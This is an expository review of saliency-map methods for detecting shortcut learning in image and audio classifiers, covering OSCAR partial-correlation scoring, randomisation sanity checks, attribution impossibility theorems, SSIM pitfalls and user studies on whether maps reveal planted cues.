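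A network can use fingers as evidence for a band aid without classifying every hand as one. Other cues are more harmful because they are enough on their own to make a classifier predict the class. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) found such cues in ImageNet by looking for pictures that contain the cue but not the object. They collected these pictures in a test set called Spurious ImageNet.

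### Comparing maps from three models

Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues such as gender or race, which have no particular location for a heatmap to show. Networks can also predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it. A map won't help much if nobody can recognise the cue in the highlighted area.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares the maps of three models:

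- The test model is the one under suspicion, such as a classifier for a lung condition.
- The baseline model learns the same task from data in which the condition is about equally common in men and women.
- The attribute model learns to predict the patient's sex from those balanced data.

OSCAR divides every map into regions and ranks the regions by their average saliency. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per model. If the test model uses features linked to sex, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's. But the two could also resemble each other just because most of the useful information in an X-ray is in the chest. OSCAR therefore also calculates a partial correlation, which removes what both rankings share with the baseline model:

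r(T, A | B) = (r(T, A) − r(T, B) · r(A, B)) / √((1 − r(T, B)²)(1 − r(A, B)²))

T, A and B are the rankings of the test, attribute and baseline models, and r is the correlation between two rankings. Suppose r(T, B) is 0.6 and r(A, B) is 0.5. If r(T, A) is 0.3, the partial correlation is zero, because the baseline accounts for all the resemblance between T and A. If r(T, A) is 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.4/√(0.64 × 0.75), or about 0.58, which suggests a shortcut.

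OSCAR requires the auditor to train two extra models, but nobody has to outline the cue or know what it looks like. The training images need labels for both the task and the suspected attribute. The auditor can therefore use OSCAR to test a suspicion about sex or scanner type, but not to discover an attribute that nobody has recorded.

Achara and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays labelled for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and sex, as well as on brain scans and celebrity photographs. The correlations reflected how strongly the training data linked the attribute to the label, and were stable across random seeds and ways of dividing the images. They also distinguished cues confined to a small area from more diffuse ones. The evidence is still correlational, because two models can rely on the same region for different reasons. A high score therefore needs a further test, such as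 altering the region.

A single ranking for the whole dataset can hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore calculate the partial correlation separately for each image. They split it into contributions from R grid cells:

partial correlation = (1 / (R − 1)) Σ z₁ · z₂

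For each cell, z₁ and z₂ are the standardised ranks of the test and attribute models after subtracting what the baseline model predicts. The positive products of z₁ and z₂ form a shortcut map. Swapping the baseline and attribute models gives a second map, which shows evidence for the intended task. The researchers join the two maps and group images whose joined maps are similar. They use the same labels and three models as OSCAR.

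They applied this to chest X-rays, skin images from ISIC2019, tissue slides, Waterbirds and CelebA. They found several shortcut patterns within a single dataset. The resulting groups had different error rates, and group membership helped identify sets of images that contained a large share of the model's mistakes. This could help a hospital narrow down which X-rays or skin images to check, but someone would still have to work out what the model was using in the highlighted cells.

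A shortcut map can also highlight a cell that both models gave unusually little weight, as the researchers acknowledge. This happens because the product of z₁ and z₂ is 2.25 whether both are 1.5 or both are −1.5. Masking the task regions substantially reduced accuracy, which supports the task maps. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions generally narrowed the gaps between groups of people, but because both changes were made together, this is weaker evidence that the shortcut maps were right.

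### Turning sound into named cues

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) automated the next step, which is to name the cue. They trained sound classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. For comparison, they trained others on clips without the second sound.

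To explain a prediction, the researchers masked combinations of tenth-of-a-second pieces of the audio clip, much as LIME does with super-pixels. They kept the most important pieces, about a tenth of the clip, and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models, which describe sounds in words, then captioned what remained. A language model condensed the captions from 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts, and the researchers kept a concept if at least three of the six models agreed on it.

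They first ran an ordinary test to find out which shortcuts the classifiers had learned. The table shows recall, averaged over the target class and all the other sounds, with and without the accompanying sound. The last column lists the recurring concept closest to that sound.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
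| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

The first four drops were statistically significant. The method clearly identified three of these four learned shortcuts, but its label for the fourth, "Continuous Sound", was at best a hint of the wind. Only one of the six captioning models identified wind.

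Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms for the dog classifier or the five comparison classifiers. The dog result is more informative because the method didn't list the clock even though the clips contained one. The comparison classifiers were an easier test because the researchers had excluded the accompanying sounds from those classifiers' target clips.

Some of the other concepts would puzzle a user who didn't know the answer. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the list included "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". Crowd noise was common in the clips, and the beeps were probably fragments of music that the masking had cut short. The captioning models had mislabeled applause as an explosion.

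## When does a saliency map misreport what the model used?

An attribution method can follow its formula exactly and still mislead people about what the model used. Some maps mostly trace the outlines in the picture and would look much the same for an untrained network. Others are identical for models that behave in opposite ways. A map also can't point to a cue that has no particular location or that is missing from the picture.

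### Maps that barely depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Both outline the bird in a picture of a bird, so someone who expects the network to use the bird may take the map's outline as confirmation.

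Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a method's maps depend on the model by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputing the maps. In one version, they started at the output and worked down block by block until the whole network was random. In another, they randomised one layer at a time. If a map hardly changes while the network loses everything it learned, the map can't be showing what the network learned.

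In a second check, the researchers shuffled the training labels to break their link to the pictures. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though it could only guess on new pictures. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
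|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the object |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, didn't change after weight randomisation either. One example used an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's ages from their bones. A trained network and a completely random one produced nearly indistinguishable guided backpropagation maps, so neither map could have helped a doctor check what the trained network relied on.

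With a black baseline, integrated gradients always assigns zero attribution to black pixels. For a white digit on a black background, even random gradients therefore produce a saliency map shaped like the digit.

Convolution can also produce outlines in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, in which a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby filter positions are active. The pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

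### Objections to the randomisation checks

Whether an integrated gradients map seems to change when the model is randomised depends on how the user displays it. The maps before and after randomisation looked alike when shown as absolute values, but when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation between the two maps fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A user who looks only at where a map is bright would miss this change.

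*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some sanity-check failures come from the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it, and a network with random weights may respond to it too. The two maps can then be similar even if the saliency method works.

They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, from two different groups of classes. They trained a ResNet-18 to name the object from the first group, and it reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for a random network. Guided backpropagation also passed a test on digits with an added shape, where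 the task was to name either the digit or the shape.

The evidence is mostly example maps that the researchers judged by eye, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. This doesn't make the method safe for ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps stayed the same. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on it. They object that the check is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods pass when the task is suitable.

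Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to using the checks as a ranking. One common measure of similarity between two maps A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that produced random dots would therefore get an excellent score, and noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

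Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. If one group of channels is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, a theorem in the paper puts the chance that random weights let the weaker group overtake a positive contribution from the stronger one at only about 3%. In networks such as ResNet-34, connections that skip layers also carry information past the randomised part. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of that network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals.

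They compared the checks with a different test, in which they blurred the 30 regions that a map ranked highest and measured how much the network's output fell. The output fell much further when the regions were ranked by guided backpropagation or several versions of LRP than when they were ranked by the gradient or integrated gradients. Several of these researchers helped to develop LRP, and they concede that blurring creates unnatural pictures. Guided backpropagation and LRP may have done well because the main object in an ImageNet photograph usually does matter to the network. A method that tends to outline the main object would then often be right, but it would be least reliable for a model that ignores the object and uses a shortcut.

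Binder and colleagues recommend treating the check as pass or fail. A method whose maps don't change at all when the weights change is unsuitable for finding shortcuts, but a larger change doesn't make a method better.

### Different models with the same map

A method can pass these checks and still give the same map for models that behave differently. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the rise in output from the baseline, and linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

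The theorem shows that for any such method and any sufficiently flexible class of models, the scores can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves. Neural networks are easily flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Let the input g be the amount of grass, with g = 1 in the picture and g = 0 in the baseline. The table compares three possible formulas for the model's score.

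| Formula for the score | g = 0 | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | Integrated gradients and SHAP | Gradient at g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(2g, 3 − 2g) | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| min(1, 2g) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Slightly thinning the grass lowers the first model's score, raises the second's and has no effect on the third's. Integrated gradients and SHAP give the grass an attribution of 1 in all three models, because the attributions must add up to 1 and there is only one input. Any rule for inferring the effect of thinning from the map would therefore give the same answer for all three models and be wrong about at least two.

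This worst-case theorem proves that such models exist within the class, but not that training usually produces them. It also doesn't rule out other ways to answer the question. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in all three models. For a larger change, the tester can run the model several times with different amounts of grass, and a single run at g = 0.8 is enough to distinguish these three. As in the editing tests, the tester first has to decide which change matters.

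A saliency map can also misreport what the model used when features are correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one is almost a multiple of another. They checked the work with 305 theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each feature in a collinear pair has effectively a 50-50 chance of ranking above the other.

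If a spurious cue and the intended feature nearly always appear together, as grass and dogs might, the random seed may determine which one a model relies on more. Caraker and colleagues address this by averaging SHAP scores over several models. The average is more stable, but it describes what this kind of training tends to produce, and a hospital that has installed one model still needs to know what that model uses.

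### Cues with no place of their own

Saliency maps work best for cues that occupy a small area, such as a hospital tag. A colour cast covers the whole picture. Suppose a model scores a picture by how reddish it is overall:

f = (1/N) Σ (r − b)

where r and b are a pixel's red and blue values and the sum runs over all N pixels. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and the gradient is equally small for each. After the usual rescaling, the gradient map is uniformly bright, which suggests no particular cue. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give each pixel (r − b)/N, so the reddest pixels get the highest scores. If the picture shows a red-brown dog on a lawn, the map highlights the dog, although the model only measures the overall tint.

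Blur would be hard to recognise for a different reason. Sharpness is visible mainly at edges, because a blank wall looks the same in or out of focus. A saliency map for a model that detects blur would therefore probably highlight outlines, just like a map for a model that recognises shapes.

Even when a cue has a clear location, the map doesn't show which property of that region the model used. If the map highlights grass, the model may be using the green colour, the thin upright shapes or the fine texture. In the picture of a cat with elephant skin, the shape and the texture occupy the same part of the image, so a map that highlights the animal doesn't show which one the model used. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) adds that a map highlighting a zebra's stripes doesn't show whether the model learned the stripes from zebras or from something else in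 the training set.

Editing the image can show whether the model is using the colour of the grass or its blades. Turning the grass grey removes only the colour, and painting it a flat green removes only the blades. If only turning it grey lowers the score for "dog", the model is probably using the colour.

A highlighted area may also contain no cue to the label. Suppose the pixel values in one part of a picture depend on both the animal and the lighting, those in another part depend only on the lighting, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second part helps the model by canceling out the lighting, even if lighting has nothing to do with the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. If a map highlights a suppressor, it correctly shows what the model used, but a developer could easily mistake the suppressor for a shortcut.

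### Cues missing from the picture

A model can also make a mistake because an expected cue is absent. Bacha and George added a red square to the bottom right corner of every training picture of a sheep and left the pictures of cows unchanged. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell the two animals apart. The network quickly learned to use the square, and it often mistook sheep for cows in test pictures that lacked the square.

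For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. It couldn't highlight the square, because the picture didn't contain one. A developer might conclude from this map that the network had used the right part of the image, but the animal was hard to recognise.

A different baseline for integrated gradients could have revealed the cue. If the baseline were a copy of the picture with the red square added, all of the attribution would fall on the corner with the square. But someone would have to suspect the square already to choose that baseline.

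Bacha and George instead look for the cue in the training pictures. They first measure how similar the effects of a training picture and the test picture on the network are:

similarity = cos(∇L(training picture), ∇L(test picture))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. If the similarity is high, a small training step on the first picture also reduces the loss on the second. They then take the gradient of this similarity with respect to the pixels of the training picture, which gives a map of the areas that influenced the test prediction.

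For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were of sheep with the square, and the maps highlighted the square. When the researchers put the square on more of the training pictures, the network recognised fewer sheep without it, and the maps gave the square more weight.

The researchers also checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they kept only the 20% of the training picture's pixels that the map ranked highest, took one training step on the result, and measured the loss on the test picture. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. This supports the maps in general, but the evidence that they can expose a shortcut comes from one large, bright square that the researchers had planted. Ordinary saliency maps of the training pictures are a simpler option and might also have revealed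 the square, since it was in every picture of a sheep.

### Maps that someone has altered

People can deliberately change a saliency map by slightly altering the picture or the model, while the predictions stay nearly the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that manipulated maps. A developer could in principle hide a model's reliance on a cue this way, so an auditor should compute the maps independently. Maps can also change unintentionally. *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, by Somani and Prasad, warns that small changes to the input or the random seed can shift the results of methods such as LIME and SHAP.

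### Comparing maps with known answers

The most direct way to measure how often saliency maps mislead is to compare them with a known answer, but nobody knows exactly what a network used to classify a real photograph. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) therefore uses ANDOR, a family of small datasets in which logical rules such as "A and B" or "A or B" determine the class. Researchers can list every set of inputs that is enough to determine the class, and the datasets also include irrelevant inputs for comparison. A saliency method fails if it scores an irrelevant input higher than a necessary one.

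In earlier experiments with ANDOR, every method analysed missed some of the necessary information in at least some situations. Many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores that were above zero or varied strongly from case to case. The order of the scores also contained information about the class, so someone who read only the highest scores could miss some of it.

Redundancy makes it harder to define which features a saliency map should mark. If the rule is "A or B" and both are true, either one alone satisfies it. Schwenke and Atzmueller require a method to mark at least one of them as relevant. The gradient and occlusion would fail in the earlier dog-and-grass example, where each gave both features a score of zero. Schwenke and Atzmueller also tested scores for pairs of inputs, which helped distinguish the logical relations.

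For chest X-rays, radiologists' outlines serve as the known answer. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on X-rays from CheXpert, and three others outlined them separately to provide a human score. Researchers compared the first pair's outlines with maps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average overlap with those outlines was 24.0% lower than the second group's, and the brightest point on its maps fell inside the outline 29.4% less often.

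The maps were least accurate for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% lower than the human score. The network detected medical devices such as tubes very well (AUC 0.969), but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Such devices can be spurious cues for a disease, and a developer using a map this imprecise could easily overlook one.

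A poor match doesn't prove that the map was wrong. If the network recognised the device from something elsewhere on the X-ray, a correct map would highlight that instead. Somani and Prasad similarly note that a network may need only a bird's beak to identify the species in a photograph, so a faithful map needn't cover the rest of the bird. But they also found that different methods often produced different maps for the same picture and network. On PASCAL VOC, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4, where 1 means that they highlighted exactly the same area.

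Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background carried no information about the label. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so a good map should highlight the shape. This expectation is only approximate, because a network might recognise a triangle from one corner.

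They used these pictures to test the scores that researchers use when there is no known answer. One popular score, average drop, measures how much the model's confidence falls when only the highlighted parts of a picture are kept. A map that highlights everything gets a perfect result, because nothing is removed. Another score, complexity, favors maps that highlight little, so a blank map does best. A map with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere did well even when these two scores were combined with a third.

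ROAD, a more reliable score, removes pixels in order of importance. If the model's confidence stays at 0.9 when the least important pixels are gone but falls to 0.2 when the most important ones are, the difference is 0.7. ROAD averages such differences over several amounts of removal. It ignores the size of the values, so Domeniconi and colleagues combined it with two other scores in a new measure called ARCC:

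ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD)

Coherency measures whether the map stays similar when the saliency method runs on only the highlighted part of the picture. On the pictures of shapes, ARCC matched the known answers better than any other score. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC did about as well as ROAD.

No attribution method had the highest ARCC on every network. On ImageNet pictures, DeepLIFT averaged 0.54 for VGG11 but only 0.07 for Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Guided Grad-CAM did comparatively well on several networks, although it had failed the weight-randomisation check. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that works well on one model will work equally well on the next.

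ARCC also penalises correct maps of widespread cues. A map with a coherency of 0.8, a complexity of 0.2 and a ROAD score of 0.7 has an ARCC of 0.76. If the model relies on a colour cast and the map correctly highlights nearly the whole picture, complexity might be 0.95. With the other two values unchanged, ARCC would fall to 0.13.

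## Can people find an unknown cue by looking at saliency maps?

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag in the horse photos without knowing beforehand that it was there, so a saliency map can reveal an unknown cue. Successes like this don't show how often people overlook a cue, because nobody can report one they missed. To measure that, researchers need to know which cue a model relies on and test participants who haven't been told about it.

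### Models that rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo and colleagues made such models for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, the 2022 study that introduced the spurious score. The models predicted a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or identified a dog's breed. The researchers added a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class as the cue.

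The researchers used the spurious score to confirm which models relied on a cue (above 0.85) and which were normal (below 0.1). They trained five models of each type with different random seeds and averaged the results.

They then compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Their three measures compare different pairs of maps:

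- **Known cue:** the map that a cue-reliant model produces for a picture with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high score means that someone who already suspects the cue could confirm it.
- **Cause for concern:** the maps that a cue-reliant model and a normal model produce for a picture without the cue. A high score means that the map gives no warning.
- **False alarm:** the maps that the same two models produce for a picture with the cue. A high score means that the map could make a normal model look as if it relied on the cue.

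The table shows the results for the tag. Each cell gives the scores for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

| Method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 |
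| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |

The maps matched the tag moderately well or better in most cases, so they could help confirm a suspicion. But for dogs, the normal models' maps scored 0.73 to 0.81 when compared with the ideal map for the tag, about as high as the maps of models that relied on the tag. With the gradient method, the normal models even scored higher (0.76 against 0.71). Large areas that are dark in both maps may explain part of this match, but a tester couldn't conclude from such a score that a model relies on the tag.

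The known-cue scores for the blur were between 0.13 and 0.35 for every method and task, so even someone who suspected the blur would have struggled to confirm it from the maps.

### Does weak similarity mean that there is no warning?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps don't reveal the tag or the stripes to someone who sees only pictures without them. The tag scores don't support this for three of the four methods. A high score would mean that the maps give no warning, but these three methods score between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, or barely above it.

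Guided backpropagation is the only method with fairly high scores, from 0.64 to 0.75. But its maps often barely change when researchers randomise a network's weights, so the two models' maps would probably look alike whatever the models had learned.

A low SSIM score doesn't prove that the maps can alert people to a spurious cue either. Two normal models that differ only in their random seed may also produce different maps. Noise alone can lower SSIM, as Binder and colleagues pointed out.

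Adebayo and colleagues don't report how similar the maps from two normal models are, although they had the models to measure this. Five models of each type would give ten normal pairs to compare with 25 mixed pairs. If the normal pairs also averaged about 0.37, the weak similarity would be ordinary variation between training runs. If they averaged 0.7, learning the cue would have changed the maps of pictures without it, and a tester would have something to find.

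Other studies suggest that ordinary variation between networks could be large enough. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the same type of network twice on chest X-rays. The SSIM between the two networks' SmoothGrad maps was only 0.176 for collapsed lungs and 0.270 for pneumonia. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures. The similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.163 for gradient maps, 0.227 for SmoothGrad and 0.270 for integrated gradients.

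Those networks had no planted cue, yet their maps differed more than the maps of the normal and cue-reliant models did. The weak similarity in the 2022 study is therefore poor evidence that the cue affected the maps. The comparison is rough because the studies used different pictures and networks, and SSIM depends on how researchers scale the maps.

A high SSIM can mislead too. In Ye and Farnia's experiment, Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of 0.872, probably because they consist of large smooth patches. But when the researchers took the 500 highest-scoring pixels from each map, only 11% of the pixels in either set were in both. Someone looking for the most important spot would often have looked in different places depending on the map.

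Even if saliency maps differ reliably between normal and cue-reliant models, the difference might not help an auditor who has only one model to inspect. Without a normal model's maps for comparison, the auditor would have to notice something odd in the map itself. The OSCAR method from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* provides such a comparison, but only for an attribute that the auditor already suspects.

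### A classifier that could read the maps

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether the maps contain any information about the cue, even if people can't see it. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single map which kind of model it came from, using maps from 70 models of each kind for training and the other 30 of each for testing.

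The pictures came from dSprites, which contains flat shapes such as hearts and ovals, and 3dshapes, which contains simple solid objects. The planted cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe or random noise over the whole picture. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on integrated-gradients maps of dSprites pictures, where guessing would give 50%.

| Planted cue | Cue's class, cue absent | Other classes, cue absent | Cue's class, cue present | Other classes, cue present |
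|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 83.7% | 59.0% | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| Stripe | 90.1% | 68.9% | 95.8% | 87.0% |
| Noise | 85.7% | 61.0% | 87.2% | 68.2% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was right at least 98.4% of the time for every cue and kind of picture. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious signal in the saliency maps of cue-free pictures from other classes, although they didn't test this with participants.

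A map can carry such information if the model stays sensitive to the place where the cue used to be. Suppose a model's score is 2 × hand + 3 × tag, where hand and tag measure the evidence in their parts of the picture. The gradient at the tag's position is 3 whether or not the tag is there, so a person might notice a bright spot over an empty corner. This can't explain the results for noise, which has no specific position.

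The experiment also shows that SSIM is a poor measure of the information in a map. For the square on 3dshapes, the cause-for-concern score was 0.828, which counts as high similarity, but the classifier was never wrong. In another test, Cardozo and colleagues compared artificial maps of pure noise and got a score of 0.996, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images.

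The constant C in the SSIM formula may explain the difference. For two unrelated noise maps, the factor that compares their patterns is

C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

If both variances are 0.01, this is 0.04 when C is 0.0009 but 0.98 when C is 1. SSIM scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers scaled their maps the same way.

Cardozo and colleagues show that saliency maps can contain traces of a cue that is absent from the picture, which weakens any claim that these maps are uninformative. But their classifier doesn't solve the problem of an unknown cue, because it learned from maps of 140 models with known answers, and the researchers trained a separate set of models for each cue. A developer who could do this would already know the cue. The pictures were also much simpler than X-rays or photographs, where ordinary differences between models might hide the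 trace.

### What 200 participants made of the maps

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, randomly choosing which of them to tell about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. Another group saw the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

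| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Cue-reliant model, not told | Cue-reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues found that only the participants who saw TCAV scores and knew about possible cues rejected the models that relied on cues. TCAV had an advantage because the list of concepts to test already included the planted cue.

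The SmoothGrad maps may have had some effect. Participants who saw them gave the cue-reliant models a median rating of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave them a 4. But a 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop a company from deploying the model. Telling participants about possible cues didn't change the SmoothGrad medians.

Medians on a five-point scale are also a crude measure. If 49 of 100 people answered 1 and the rest answered 3, the median would be 3, although almost half had firmly rejected the model. The ratings don't show how many participants could have named the cue. The paper is about practitioners, but 52 of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning and another 47 had only limited familiarity, so specialists might do better.

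### Studies in which maps helped

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study, gave more encouraging results. The study trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network matched 97% of them to the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned the cue.

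The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. The similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods, but below 0.08 for two variants of SmoothGrad. In a more lenient comparison, all 15 methods scored at least 0.78, and one of the SmoothGrad variants rose from 0.075 to 0.98. The ideal map in that comparison came partly from each method's own map of the empty background, so a high score partly reflected the similarity between two maps from the same method.

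Fifty-four participants then acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs alongside the model's predictions and maps, and used the same kind of rating scale.

| Maps shown | Normal model | Background-reliant model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants said that the background-reliant model's maps didn't highlight the part of the picture they had expected, but some recommended the model anyway. With other faulty models, such as one trained on wrong labels, participants relied mainly on the predictions rather than the maps. The researchers note that people already know what dogs look like and might rely more on maps in an unfamiliar task.

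The gap between the normal and faulty models was two points for SmoothGrad, compared with one point in the 2022 study. The gap was probably larger because a background covers most of the picture, so people notice when a map highlights it more easily than when a map highlights a small tag.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested understanding more strictly by asking participants to predict how a classifier would label new pictures, since someone who has worked out a model's rule should be able to apply it. They recruited 1,150 people online and gave each person one kind of map or none. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures without maps.

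The husky-or-wolf task used a classifier that relied on the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. Another classifier sorted leaves into two plant families, and a third confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and foxes, the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures shown, so participants couldn't succeed only by recognising the animal. One group saw "unrelated maps", which a program computed from the picture without using the classifier.

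The table shows the share of correct predictions in the last round.

| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated maps | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

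Over the three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so for leaves. No method helped with foxes.

The husky result is good evidence that maps can help people discover a cue. Everyone saw the same kind of examples, and people who also saw Grad-CAM maps did about 21 percentage points better than those who didn't. But half of the examples were mistakes, in which the background and the animal pointed to different answers. An i.i.d. test set would contain far fewer such mistakes, so the cue would be harder to spot.

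Colin and colleagues think that the maps failed on foxes because they show which part of the image a model uses, such as the ears, but not which feature of that part it uses. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. With only three tasks, other explanations are possible. For example, the fox classifier may not have had any rule as simple as "snow means wolf".

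They also found that the methods that scored best on a common automatic test of faithfulness weren't the ones that helped people most. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, concludes that saliency maps are good enough to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. He proposes extracting the visual concepts that a model uses and showing people those as well as the maps.

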